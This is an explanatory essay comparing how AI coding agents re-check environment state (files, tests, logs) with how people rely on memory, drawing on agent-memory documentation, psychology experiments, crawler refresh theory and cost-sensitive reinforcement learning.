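# Looking again instead of remembering: how far cheap re-observation gives AI agents an advantage over human memory

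## What does it mean for an agent to look again rather than remember?

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop, calling tools and receiving their results until it has an answer. The tools connect it to an environment, which for a coding agent means files, databases, running programs, web pages and accounts. The environment's state is the condition of all these things at a given moment. Over a long task, the agent learns many facts about that state and later needs some of them again. It can rely on what it read or wrote earlier, or it can query the environment again, often with one short command. This second query is called re-observation. A person who doubts a memory of a past event usually can't check it this way, so re-observation seems to give software an advantage, though how large depends on which questions a second query can answer.

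### What the agent has in front of it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request and standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the file README.md. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a final answer.

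The model keeps nothing about the task from one call to the next. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, calls this statelessness. Whatever an agent seems to remember of its work is text that the harness has included in the model's input again.

The context window is everything the model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers who use Claude, compares it to working memory. The window has limited space and tool results count towards the limit, so an agent that reads many large files fills it quickly. As the window fills, models get worse at recalling what is in it, an effect called context rot.

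Compaction replaces the older part of an agent's history with a shorter summary before the context window overflows, so that work can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which the model writes the summary and developers can choose to keep the most recent turns word for word. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, preserves architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, discards redundant tool outputs, and continues with the summary plus the five files it accessed most recently. A more limited variant only clears old tool results. Anthropic considers this one of the safest forms of compaction because an agent has little need for a raw result from deep in its history. That seems right for the contents of a file, which the agent can open again, but less clearly right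 for the output of a command that might give a different result if run again.

Agents also write notes about the environment or their own work, which they may read later. Compaction summaries and memory files that outlive the conversation are both notes in this sense. Claude Code keeps a folder of memory files for each project. It loads the start of an index file into every new conversation and opens the detailed files when it needs them.

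### Three ways to find the value of X

Suppose an agent needs the port number in a configuration file (a port is the numbered channel on which a program accepts network connections). If the agent opened the file earlier and the text is still in its context window, it can read the number there. That copy is exact as of the time of reading, but it doesn't change when somebody edits the file. If the text is gone, the agent may have a note with the number in it. The note can be stale, meaning it was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is, or it can have been wrong from the start, because models make mistakes. The agent can also open the file again and read the current number.

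Luo and colleagues write the agent's choice of its next action as

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ)

where π is the model's policy, a probability distribution over possible actions. The action aₜ at step t depends on the standing instructions I, on the current observation oₜ, and on mₜ, the material that the agent has retrieved from its memory store. To look again, in these terms, is to spend an action on getting X into the next observation instead of taking it from mₜ. Both arrive as text in the same window, though, and a wrong value in mₜ need not look wrong. As Luo and colleagues point out, outdated knowledge often fails without any overt sign, since it can still be relevant to the question at hand. A stale port number looks exactly like a port number.

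Some designers respond by storing less. With just-in-time retrieval, the agent keeps a pointer, such as a file path, a saved query or a link, and loads the content only when it needs it. Claude Code finds files with ordinary search commands, so it doesn't depend on an index that may be out of date. Anthropic concedes that exploring at run time is slower than fetching data prepared in advance, and Claude Code combines the two approaches. It loads a file of project instructions, CLAUDE.md, at the start and searches for the rest. After a compaction, Claude Code reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but Anthropic's documentation warns that an instruction the user only typed into the conversation may be lost.

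### State, event and reason

So far X has been a fact about how things stand now. Notes hold other sorts of claim as well. Take an agent that spends a morning setting up a small web service and leaves itself this note:

> The config sets port 8080. The tests passed at noon. I chose 8080 because 80 was taken.

After a compaction, the agent rereads the note and has to decide how much of it to trust.

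The port is easy. The agent opens the configuration file and finds 8080, or finds something else, and either way it now knows what the file sets. If the number is 9090, the look does not reveal whether the note went stale or was wrong all along, but for most purposes that hardly matters. (It has also only learned about the file. A server that started before the last edit may still be listening on the old port, and finding that out takes a different query.)

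If the agent runs the tests again at three, it learns whether they pass at three. The result doesn't establish whether they passed at noon, because the code may have changed since then. A record of the noon run made by something other than the agent's own narration, such as a log line from the test server with a time and a result, would settle the claim. Without such a record, the agent can restore the noon version of the code, if the version history holds it, and run the tests on that. This is good evidence, but it comes from a new run and assumes that nothing else that affects the tests has changed since noon.

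Fowler (2005), in *Event Sourcing*, makes the same distinction for business software. You can query an application's state to find out where you are, but sometimes you also want to know how you got there. He proposes storing every change as an event in a sequence, so that you can query the history too. Most environments that agents work in keep such a history for some things but not others. Git, the version control system that most programmers use, stores each change that somebody commits but not the edits made between commits.

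One sentence in an agent's notes can mix claims that differ in how well the agent can check them by looking again. When Anthropic had Claude play Pokémon, Claude kept running tallies. In one that Anthropic quotes, Claude recorded that it had been training its Pokémon on Route 1 for 1,234 steps and that Pikachu had gained 8 levels towards a target of 10. Claude can look at the game to see Pikachu's current level, but to check the gain of 8 it also needs the starting level, which the current level doesn't reveal. It can't check the step count by looking, because the count describes only what has already happened.

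That leaves the reason for choosing 8080, which contains two claims. The first is that another program was using port 80 when the agent chose. This is a fact about the past, like the test run, and a system log might show it. The second is that the agent picked 8080 for that reason. Even if port 80 was busy, the agent could have picked 8080 for another reason, for instance because Unix-like systems traditionally let only privileged programs use ports below 1024, or because many tutorials use 8080. The configuration file would be the same in every case.

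If an agent commits a change to git with the message "use 8080, 80 is taken", git records that the change happened and which line changed, but the reason in the message is still the agent's own account. The closest thing to a first-hand source is the reasoning text that many models write before they act. According to Anthropic, newer Claude models keep this text in the context by default, while for older ones the system strips it from earlier turns. Once compaction has replaced those turns with a summary, the agent has only the summary's version. Even the full text is the model's account of its choice, and may not give the whole cause.

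Software teams had this problem long before there were agents. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) describes the motivation behind decisions as one of the hardest things to track during a project. Teams that use arc42, a template for documenting software architecture, record their important decisions and the reasons for them, because developers can often see a decision in the source code without knowing the reason for it.

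Claude Code follows a similar rule when it takes automatic notes. According to Anthropic, it skips what it can derive from the codebase, such as architecture and file paths, and keeps, among other things, decisions that can't be found in the code or the git history. This is a sensible use of limited space, but the more strictly an agent follows the rule, the more its memory consists of claims that it can't check by looking at the code.

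GitHub's memory system for Copilot, its coding assistant, does store facts about the code, but it makes them checkable (GitHub, 2026). Each note contains a fact, a reason, and citations to the file names and line numbers that support the fact. Before using a note, the agent is supposed to open the cited lines on the branch it is working on. If they contradict the note, it stores a corrected version. GitHub's engineers tested this by planting false notes that cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines, and report that the agents caught the contradictions in all test cases. They do not give the number of cases, and a citation to a nonexistent line is probably the easiest kind of error to catch.

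GitHub's example note states that the API version (the version number of the interface that other programs use) must match in three files, and it cites one line in each. An agent can open those lines to check whether the versions do match. But the lines alone cannot confirm that they must match, a rule that a reviewing agent inferred from seeing somebody change all three together. Individual users' preferences are even harder to check against the code. For those, GitHub says only in its documentation that Copilot "uses its best judgment" about whether they still apply.

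### When a second look settles the matter

An agent can settle a claim by looking again if the relevant state persists, the agent can reach it, it has the resources to look, and what it reads does not derive from the note it is checking.

An agent can look again only at what still exists. The port number in a configuration file is still there to read, but the program that occupied port 80 in the morning may have quit an hour ago. The agent also needs the right tools and permissions. Codex, for example, runs its commands inside a sandbox that can restrict access to files and the network, so it may be unable to see a setting on a production server outside that sandbox, even if the setting is stable. The time and compute required also vary. Reading one line of a file takes almost none, while rerunning a test suite can take six hours.

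The condition about derivation is the easiest to overlook, because a look that violates it feels like any other look. For example, an agent might use its note to write a setup guide that lists the port as 8080. If it later checks the note against the guide, the two will agree, but their agreement is no evidence that the note is right. The same thing happens when a summary repeats a note and a later note repeats the summary, since all three texts derive from one reading of one file. Citing code avoids this problem only if the code doesn't derive from the note too. If the agent has edited the configuration file to match its note, the file shows that the port is now set to 8080, but not that the note was right before the edit.

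Claude Code stamps its memory files with the time of writing, which helps an agent judge how old a claim is but may not be when anyone last checked it against the environment. Copilot's agents come closer to recording that, because they renew a note's timestamp after confirming that its citations still hold.

The later questions cover these conditions, starting with how often people can meet them when they doubt a memory. For agents, much depends on how many resources another look takes and on which states disappear or remain inaccessible. Even an agent that meets all four conditions may not look, or may look and still believe its note.

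## Can people look again too?

People look again all the time. Someone who doubts that the back door is locked tries the handle, and a cook who has lost track of a recipe goes back to the page. Both are checking something that still exists and is within reach. The argument that people and agents differ in their ability to look again depends on memories of events, because a person who doubts such a memory often has nothing to check it against.

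### What people have when they can't look

People remember an event by rebuilding it from whatever comes to mind and filling gaps with what they know about how such things usually go. They also have to work out where each piece came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry, gives everyday examples, such as working out whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it, or whether a witness really saw the defendant with a knife or heard about the knife later.

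The standard account comes from Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in a review also titled *Source Monitoring*. In their framework, people infer a memory's source from its qualities, because the memory has no label naming the source. These qualities include how much visual detail it has, whether it comes with a time and place, and whether it fits with what else they know. People can therefore mistake something they vividly imagined for something they saw, or a real event they remember in little detail for a thought. Johnson and colleagues use the framework to discuss errors in eyewitness testimony, fiction that people come to take for fact, and cryptomnesia, in which people mistake a remembered idea for a new one of their own.

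The person who is unsure about the medication can't go back to breakfast and watch, but they may have a record. If they use a pill organiser with a compartment for each day, they can check whether Tuesday's is empty. With an ordinary bottle they can count the pills, but the count only helps if they know how many there were yesterday. Claude had the same problem with Pikachu's levels. Without a record or a witness, the person has to rely on source monitoring.

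An agent that is unsure whether it ran the tests can often find a log line, while a person who is unsure whether they took a pill often has nothing to check. The agent has an advantage here, but its work left a record and the person's action didn't. The comparison doesn't show that people rely on memory when they have something to look at.

### Looking instead of remembering

Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. A robot that plans from an internal map has to update the map as things move. If the robot senses its surroundings often enough, it can act on what is there now and needs much less of a map.

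Psychologists were making a similar claim about people. In *Solving the "real" mysteries of visual perception*, O'Regan (1992) proposed that the world works as a kind of external memory store, which people access by moving their eyes to the right place. Most people feel that they see a whole scene at once in rich detail. O'Regan argued that this feeling is a kind of illusion, which arises because whenever people wonder about some part of the scene, they can immediately see its detail by looking.

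Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz (1995), in *Memory representations in natural tasks*, studied this kind of looking with a copying task. People saw a pattern of eight coloured blocks on a computer screen and used a mouse to build a copy next to it from loose blocks. The pattern stayed in view throughout. People commonly looked at it twice for a single block, once before picking up a block of the right colour and again before putting it down. They seem to have gone back for the position rather than hold it in mind for a second or two. They could have remembered the colour and position from one look, or even memorised several blocks at a time, which is well within the limits of working memory according to Pelz's *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*.

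This is close to an agent's just-in-time retrieval, and people also seem to remember where information is, much as an agent keeps a file path. In a later block-copying experiment, Hayhoe, Karn and colleagues (2001) found that people used precise memory of where things were to aim their eye movements. They take this as evidence against the common idea that people store only a sparse, abstract version of a scene. Looking again therefore still uses memory, since a person who doesn't know where the information is has to search for it first.

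Psychologists disagree about why people look so much. Ballard's group thought that people are biased towards saving memory, even when it takes longer. By their measurements, looking twice took about 3 seconds per block and looking once took 1.5 seconds, yet people mostly looked twice. Gray, Sims and colleagues (2006) point out in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* that people looked only once near the end of the pattern, when they had already looked at it many times and may have learned part of it. If so, the 1.5 seconds leaves out the time they had already spent memorising, and looking twice may have wasted less time than the measurements suggest.

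### What an extra second does

In the original copying task, looking again took only an eye movement. Gray and Fu (2004), in *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, tested what people do when looking again takes slightly more effort. They had 72 undergraduates program a simulated video recorder to record four television shows. For each show, students set the start time, end time, day and channel, which were listed in a window below the recorder. They kept programming each show until they got it right twice in a row.

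Gray and Fu divided the students into three groups of 24. One group could see the show's details at all times. In the second group, grey boxes covered the details during each attempt, and students had to move the mouse to a box and click on it to read what was underneath. The third group also had the grey boxes, but had to memorise the details and pass a test on them before every attempt.

Gray and Fu predicted the results from estimates of how long each way of getting a detail takes:

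| Group | Time to look | Time to recall |
|---|---|---|
| Details in view | 500 ms | 500–1,000 ms |
| Grey boxes | 1,000–1,500 ms | 500–1,000 ms |
| Grey boxes, details memorised | 1,000–1,500 ms | 100–300 ms |

If people choose whichever is faster, looking or remembering, students with the details in view should mostly look. Students with grey boxes should often rely on half-learned details and so make the most mistakes. The memorisers should hardly look at all.

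The students behaved much as predicted. Those with grey boxes clicked on a box an average of 1.31 times per correct attempt. Each show had four details, so they must have set most of them from memory. The memorisers clicked 0.05 times per attempt. Gray and Fu then tracked the eyes of eight more students who had the details in view. These students looked at the details about 4.3 times as often as the grey-box group had clicked.

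The memorisers also needed significantly fewer attempts than either of the other groups to get the shows right. The grey-box group needed the most attempts on average, though the difference between it and the group with the details in view wasn't statistically significant. Gray and Fu also found that 75% of the grey-box students had to come back to a setting at least once because they had moved on before it was right, compared with 50% of those who had the details in view and 42% of the memorisers.

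This doesn't show that memory is better than looking, because the memorisers studied before each attempt and Gray and Fu's estimates leave that time out. The other students made mistakes that they could have avoided by comparing their settings with the list before ending an attempt. They had a reason to check, since each failure kept them in the experiment for longer. Yet the grey-box students did most of their looking just before they set a value and almost none just after. Gray and Fu suggest that they were complacent because a value they had just set felt right. An extra half-second or so seems to be enough to make people rely on a shaky memory when they could see the correct answer with one click.

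Gray and colleagues later found the same pattern in the block-copying task. They covered the pattern and varied what people had to do to uncover it. The results of their first experiment, with averages per eight-block trial except for the length of the first look, were:

| To see the pattern | Looks | Length of first look | Blocks placed correctly after first look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a key | 6.8 | 1.2 s | 1.7 |
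| Move the cursor onto it | 6.4 | 1.2 s | 1.9 |
| Move the cursor onto it and wait 1 s | 4.1 | 2.3 s | 2.9 |

When it took longer to see the pattern, people looked fewer times and memorised more from each look. The times needed to press the key and to move the cursor differ by an estimated 46 milliseconds, and people did about the same with both. In another experiment, people had to click a button to see the pattern, and shrinking the button reduced the average number of looks from 5.1 to 3.5. In a third, people had to wait between 0 and 3.2 seconds, and the number of looks fell as the wait grew.

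Gray and colleagues conclude that people choose between looking and remembering to save time, with no special preference for looking. Their disagreement with Ballard's group matters little for a comparison with agents, since both accept that people look often when looking takes little time or effort. Factors other than time may also matter. Luo and Franchak (2022) list several that researchers have identified, including the consequences of errors and previous training.

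All these experiments used states that persisted, so people could check the pattern or the show's details again. The results therefore refute the claim that people must rely on memory where agents can look, but only for such states. They don't show that people can look again at an event once it is over.

### Checking the stove twenty times

Someone who turns off the gas and looks at the knobs before leaving home knows, while looking, that the gas is off. Once they are on the bus, they can only remember having looked. They could go home and check again, but after leaving they would have to rely on memory again.

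People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often check the same thing many times and still doubt their memory. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, van den Hout and Kindt (2003) tried to find out why by giving healthy volunteers a virtual gas stove with six rings. Participants turned three rings on, turned them off again and checked them. Then they answered questions about which rings they had just checked, and rated their confidence and how vivid and detailed the memory was. Half of them then repeated the routine with various combinations of rings, while the other half did the same with virtual light bulbs. After twenty rounds, everyone used the stove once more and answered the same questions.

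Van den Hout and Kindt ran this experiment twice, with 39 and 40 people. Both times, the people who had kept checking the stove still remembered accurately which rings they had checked last, but they had much less confidence in the memory, and it was less vivid and detailed. The people who had checked light bulbs showed no such drop. The first round of questions may have alerted the light-bulb group to the second and kept their confidence artificially high, so a third experiment, with 40 people, left out the first round. It gave the same result.

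The researchers' explanation is that a familiar routine requires less attention to how things look, so the memory it leaves is less vivid and people trust it less. This fits the source-monitoring account, in which people use visual detail to judge whether something really happened.

Van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues (2017), in *OCD-like checking in the lab*, pooled 28 studies of this kind with more than 1,600 participants. Repeated checking lowered confidence by 0.89 standard deviations (Hedges's g), a large effect. It also lowered accuracy by 0.34 in the 17 studies that reported it, although most of the individual studies were too small to detect this. So people who check repeatedly have some reason to trust their memory less, but they lose far more confidence than accuracy. Jarrett (2006), in *How anxious checking makes us doubt our memory*, describes a study by Adam Radomsky and his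 collaborators at Concordia University, who used a real stove instead of a simulation and also found that repeated checking made people doubt their memory.

These results don't show that looking fails. The participants doubted their memory of the last check, and another look at the stove could not have helped them remember it, because every ring was off at the end of a round, whichever three they had used. Dek, van den Hout and colleagues (2010) tested 70 healthy people and stated their finding in the paper's title, *Repeated checking causes distrust in memory but not in attention and perception*.

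All the participants in these studies were people, so the results don't show whether repeated checks affect agents similarly. A comparable test would be fairly easy to build. An agent could read the same setting twenty times while doing other work, then report what the last check found and how sure it was. A second agent would make the same number of tool calls in between, but on unrelated files. The result would probably depend on whether the outputs were still in the context window. If they were, the agent could reread the last one, though twenty nearly identical outputs might make it harder to pick out. After compaction, the agent would have only what was in the summary.

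### A better comparison

The fairest human to compare with a coding agent is a programmer at the same computer. Both can open the configuration file, rerun the tests and read the git history, but neither can go back to see what wasn't recorded, such as which program was using port 80 on Tuesday morning. The difference between people and agents is therefore one of degree. It depends on how much of the work leaves records, how much time and effort each look takes, and what memory each falls back on when it can't look.

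Agents probably have their clearest advantage in records. The harness handles every command and result, so it can save them all word for word. A human programmer's commands may be logged too, but questions to a colleague in the corridor, whiteboard sketches and ideas on the way home usually aren't. Nurses and plumbers do most of their work away from any log. The agent's advantage can shrink, though. Some people wear cameras that take a photograph every 30 seconds, and an agent loses much of its advantage if its harness throws the logs away.

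A person can look at information already in view in about half a second, by Gray and Fu's estimate, while an agent has to make a tool call and process the result to see the current state. Agents do better when the information is out of view. Gray and Fu mention operators of industrial plants, who may have to get up and cross the room to read a display, and expect such people to rely on memory more. For an agent, a file in a distant folder takes about as much effort to open as one close by, provided that it has the path and permission. But it can't check a gas stove unless somebody has connected the stove to a network.

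When they can't look, people and agents rely on different kinds of memory. A person has a reconstruction with no reliable label for its source. Cues such as vividness and detail often help, although the stove experiments show that these cues can weaken much more than the memory itself. An agent has text. If a test result is still in its context window, the agent has an exact copy marked as tool output, which is better than any human memory. But if compaction has reduced the history to a summary that includes the words "tests pass", the agent can't tell from the summary whether it ran the tests or only made a change that it expected to pass them. This is the medication problem again, but the agent has less to go on than the person does, because a sentence about a test run that never happened can be as clear and detailed as a sentence about a real one. To find out, the agent needs something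 like the pill organiser, such as a saved log from the test run.

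## When is a second look worth its cost?

An agent can check the port in its notes by opening the configuration file, but an agent that rechecked every note before every action would get little else done. The students who programmed a video recorder seem to have looked or relied on memory depending on which was faster. An agent also has to consider the consequences of a wrong note, which for a port can range from a failed connection to a broken service.

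### A rule for one note

Let e be the probability that the note was wrong from the start, and r the change rate, which is how often the fact changes per hour on average. If changes happen independently of one another and at a constant rate (mathematicians call this a Poisson process), the probability that none happens in t hours is exp(−rt). The note is right after t hours if the agent wrote it correctly and nothing has changed since. The probability that it is wrong is therefore

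p = 1 − (1 − e) exp(−rt) = e + (1 − e)(1 − exp(−rt))

Let p be the probability that a note is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong note, and c the cost of a look. Suppose for now that a look always reveals the truth. An agent loses pL on average if it trusts the note and c if it looks, so the agent should look when pL is greater than c.

For example, suppose the agent gets 2% of its notes wrong, the port changes once every 100 hours on average, and the note is a day old. With e = 0.02, r = 0.01 and t = 24,

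p = 0.02 + 0.98 × (1 − exp(−0.24)) ≈ 0.23

In this illustration, looking again costs $0.03. If the agent is about to deploy a service and a wrong port would cause $5 of damage, trusting the note costs $1.15 on average, about 38 times the cost of looking. If the agent is only testing a connection and a failed attempt would waste $0.05, trusting the note costs about $0.011 on average. This is less than half the cost of looking, so the agent should try the port without checking it first.

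The agent is equally unsure in both cases, so its doubt alone doesn't determine whether it should look. An agent that looked whenever it was, say, 20% unsure would waste money on the connection test.

Solving for t gives the age at which a note becomes worth checking:

t = (1/r) ln[(1 − e)/(1 − c/L)]

With the same values of e, r and c, this works out as follows:

| Loss from a wrong note | Age at which a look starts to pay |
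|---|---|
| $5 | at once |
| $1 | 1 hour |
| $0.50 | 4 hours |
| $0.10 | 34 hours |
| $0.05 | 90 hours |
| $0.03 or less | never |

If acting on a wrong note would cost $5, the agent should check even a note it has just written, because a 2% chance that it wrote the note wrongly costs $0.10 on average, more than the $0.03 cost of a look. Looking is never worthwhile when a wrong note would cost $0.03 or less, because the look costs at least as much as the mistake.

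The formula slightly overstates p, since a port can change and then change back. The rule also covers only one use of the note. If the agent will make three connections in the next few minutes and would lose $0.05 on each if the note is wrong, one look saves about $0.034 on average and is just worth its cost. This assumes the agent would repeat its mistake. If it would check the port after the first failed connection, the later connections would not increase the savings from looking beforehand.

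### When the look itself can be wrong

A look can miss a change, or it can contradict a note that was right, for instance if the agent opens the wrong copy of a file. Let m be the probability that a look misses an error in a wrong note, and f the probability that it raises a false alarm about a right one. Suppose the agent always believes the look, and that acting on a false alarm also costs L. It should then look when

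[p(1 − m) − (1 − p)f] L > c

The first term in the brackets is the probability that the look corrects a wrong note, and the second is the probability that it replaces a right value with a wrong one. With m = 0.1 and f = 0.05, checking the day-old note before the $5 deployment still saves about $0.84, before subtracting $0.03 for the look.

For a note the agent has just written, though, p is only 0.02 and the bracket is negative. Looking would do more harm than good even if it used no resources, because false alarms about correct notes would outnumber corrections of wrong ones. The agent should now wait until the note is about four hours old before checking it, whereas with perfect looks it should have checked at once.

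The harm comes from believing every look. By Bayes' rule, if a look contradicts the new note, the probability that the note is wrong is only

0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

The same calculation gives 84% for the day-old note. An agent that took this into account would accept the correction to the old note but look for further evidence before discarding the day-old one. With these error rates, it would have to remember each note's age as well as its contents.

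### Looking on a schedule

Some notes cause losses for as long as they are out of date. Suppose an agent maintains a status page for customers, and a wrong entry costs h per hour until the agent corrects it. If the agent looks every T hours, it pays c/T per hour for looking. Immediately after a look the entry is right, and s hours later it is out of date with probability 1 − exp(−rs). Averaging over the interval gives a total cost per hour of

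C(T) = c/T + h[1 − (1 − exp(−rT))/(rT)]

If the fact rarely changes between looks, the bracket is approximately rT/2. The probability of a change in the interval is about rT, and on average the change comes halfway through, so the entry is wrong for the remaining half. The total is then about c/T + hrT/2. A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second, and the sum is smallest when they are equal, at

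T ≈ √(2c/(hr))

With c = $0.03, r = 0.01 and h = $0.10, the agent should look about every 7.7 hours, or every 8.0 hours by the exact formula. Small errors in the interval add little to the total cost. Even an agent that waits twice as long as it should pays only about 25% more, because it spends less on looks, which offsets part of the added cost of being out of date.

The approximation breaks down for facts that change quickly. The exact cost is lowest where

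c = (h/r)[1 − (1 + rT) exp(−rT)]

As T increases, the bracket rises from 0 towards 1, so the right-hand side never reaches h/r. If a look costs h/r or more, no interval satisfies the equation and scheduled looking is never worthwhile. This is because the entry stays correct for 1/r hours on average after a look, and a correct entry saves at most h per hour, so a look can't be worth more than h/r.

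Suppose the status page shows the length of a queue that changes every six minutes on average. If an accurate entry is worth $0.10 per hour, each look provides an average of six minutes of accuracy, worth one cent, but costs three cents. The agent should therefore stop keeping the entry up to date and, when a decision depends on the queue length, look just before deciding. The chance that the queue has changed then depends on the delay between the look and the action. It is 1.4% after five seconds, compared with 63% for a note that is six minutes old.

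### Why crawlers shouldn't chase the fastest pages

Search engines keep copies of millions of web pages and use a program called a crawler to revisit the originals. The crawler can't visit every page constantly, and more visits to one page mean fewer to others, so search engines have to decide how often to revisit each page.

Cho and Garcia-Molina show in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness* that, if the aim is to have as many copies as possible up to date, visiting all pages equally often is always better than the more obvious policy of visiting them in proportion to how often they change. They returned to the subject in *Effective page refresh policies for Web crawlers* (2003).

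Their simplest example has two pages and a crawler that can make only one visit per day. The slow page changes once a day and the fast page once in each ninth of a day, at unpredictable moments within those periods. If the crawler visits the slow page at midday, there is a one in two chance that the page has already changed, in which case the new copy stays correct for the remaining half day. The expected gain is a quarter of a day. If it visits the fast page in the middle of one of its periods, the chance is the same, but the new copy stays correct for only an eighteenth of a day, so the expected gain is 1/36 of a day. The visit to the slow page is worth nine times as much.

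With ten visits a day, the crawler can afford to visit both. Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for the average share of time that a copy is up to date, if the crawler visits at regular intervals and changes follow a Poisson process, is

F = (1 − exp(−x))/x

where x is the page's change rate divided by its visit rate. Under the proportional policy, x is 1 for both pages and each copy is up to date 63% of the time. With five visits each, the fast page's copy is up to date 46% of the time and the slow page's 91%, an average of 68.5%. The slow page gains more than the fast page loses.

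For any mix of change rates, visiting all pages equally gives an average F at least as high as the proportional policy does. This is because F is a convex function of x, falling steeply at first and then flattening out, and the average of a convex function over different values is at least as high as the function at their average. Equal visits give the average of F over different values of x, while the proportional policy gives every page the average x.

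Visiting every page equally often isn't the best policy either. In another of their examples, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the crawler can make five visits a day in total. The best visit rates are 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 times a day. The page that changes most often gets no visits, for the same reason that the agent should give up on the queue length. Because the total is limited, each visit to one page takes a visit away from another, which in this example rules out visiting any page that changes more than about 4.6 times a day.

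Cho and Garcia-Molina crawled about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999. About 23% of the pages changed more than once a day. They used these data to predict how a crawler would perform if it stored 100 million pages and made an average of one visit per page per month. The proportional policy would keep only 12% of the copies up to date, equal visits 57%, and the best policy 62%. So most of the improvement over the proportional policy comes from visiting all pages equally often, and the best policy adds only five percentage points.

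The result depends on the crawler's aim. If the aim is to minimise how long copies have been out of date, Cho and Garcia-Molina find that the crawler should visit fast-changing pages slightly more often. In the five-page example, the rates run from 0.84 for the slowest page to 1.09 for the fastest. If the aim is to gain as much information as possible from updates, Pandey (2003) proves in *Proportional vs. Uniform* that the proportional policy always beats equal visits. An agent that needs a correct port number is in Cho and Garcia-Molina's situation. An agent that watches a page for new security warnings is closer to Pandey's, because each warning it catches is useful even if another soon follows.

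Cho and Garcia-Molina also treat all pages as equally important, which an agent shouldn't do with its notes. They found in preliminary work that a page twice as important should be visited more often, but not necessarily twice as often. The square-root formula gives the same result for facts that rarely change, since doubling h makes the agent look about 1.4 times as often.

### Learning when to look

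So far we have considered each note separately, but an agent's actions also change what it will need to know later. Researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step, the world is in some state, and the agent takes an action and gets a reward. The next state depends on the current state, the action, and possibly chance. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent can't see the state directly, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state.

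Nam, Fleming and Brunskill (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs*, study a type of POMDP in which the agent decides at every step whether to give up some reward to see the exact state. If it doesn't, it sees nothing and has to rely on its belief about the state. The agents are small programs that learn from rewards by trial and error, not language models, but they face the same choice between looking again and relying on what they already believe.

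In the version in *Act-Then-Measure* (Krale, Simão and Jansen, 2023), the agent looks when the "measuring value" is zero or more. The measuring value is the expected improvement in the agent's later decisions minus c, the cost of the look. In the paper's example, one action earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and a look would reveal which of two actions is right. The agent earns 0.8 on average without looking and 1 − c with a look, so it should look if c is at most 0.2. This is the same rule as for a single note, with p = 0.2 and L = 1.

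Krale and colleagues' method saves computation by choosing each action as if the agent were about to learn the state at no cost, and only then deciding whether to look. This can go wrong when the chosen action is good only if the agent keeps looking afterwards. They prove that the loss is never greater than the cost of looking at every step.

*Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier program, AMRL-Q, which learns to predict the state while it learns how to act. The paper reports that AMRL-Q shifts from costly looks to its own predictions as training goes on. Krale and colleagues point out that it ends up never looking, however little a look costs. After each step, AMRL-Q updates its estimates for acting with a look and without one. It uses the same reward and next state for both, but subtracts the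 cost from the estimate for looking. Looking can therefore only seem worse, because the estimates leave out the better decisions that follow a look.

Krale and colleagues compared the two methods on a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. When every move went as planned, neither method looked and both always succeeded. When each move had a 50% chance of carrying the agent two squares instead of one, their method looked 2.65 times per attempt and scored 0.75 on average after a deduction for each look, while AMRL-Q scored 0.41 without looking. In a third version, moves often went sideways and no method scored above 0.04, whether it looked or not. Looking helped when the agent's predictions were unreliable but it could still act usefully on what it saw.

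As *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) points out, an agent with a perfect model of how the world changes may still need to look, because the model gives it only the probabilities of what happens next. The agent can know that a port changes every 100 hours on average without knowing whether it changed last night.

Agents can also learn how long to go between looks. Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023), in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, built a program that chooses an action and how many times to repeat it before checking the state again. When balancing a pole on a cart, it took 1.27 unobserved steps for every observed one, compared with 0.37 for an earlier program, and kept the pole up longer. They argue that an agent that doesn't look can't know what reward it has earned, although most earlier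 work assumes it can. Similarly, a coding agent that skips the tests after editing a file saves a test run but doesn't find out whether the edit worked.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of rules for deciding when to look again. *Gather or Act?* (2026) covers rules for responding to incidents in computer-controlled physical systems, where a responder can gather more information or act at once. In its test set of difficult cases, gathering was the better choice in only 14% of decisions, so a rule that never gathered was right 86% of the time. No other rule was more accurate. Yet its average regret (how much worse its choices turned out than the best ones) was 6.35 points, compared with 1.95 for a learned rule that gathered too often, because its rare mistakes were serious. For the same reason, the number of times an agent looks unnecessarily is a poor guide to how well it decides when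 to look.

### Searching instead of checking

Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, apply the POMDP framework to language model agents. Their agent has a question and a body of material too large for its context window, such as a code repository. It calls tools to read parts of the material until it decides to answer. The aim is to maximise

Success − λ × (total cost of tool calls)

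on average, where Success is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets how much the cost matters.

In this model, what the agent sees depends only on its query and the material, which never changes, so repeating a query gives the same result. A second look can restore something the agent has forgotten, but it can't reveal a change. The model therefore fits an agent that has lost earlier text from its context window, but not one whose notes may be out of date.

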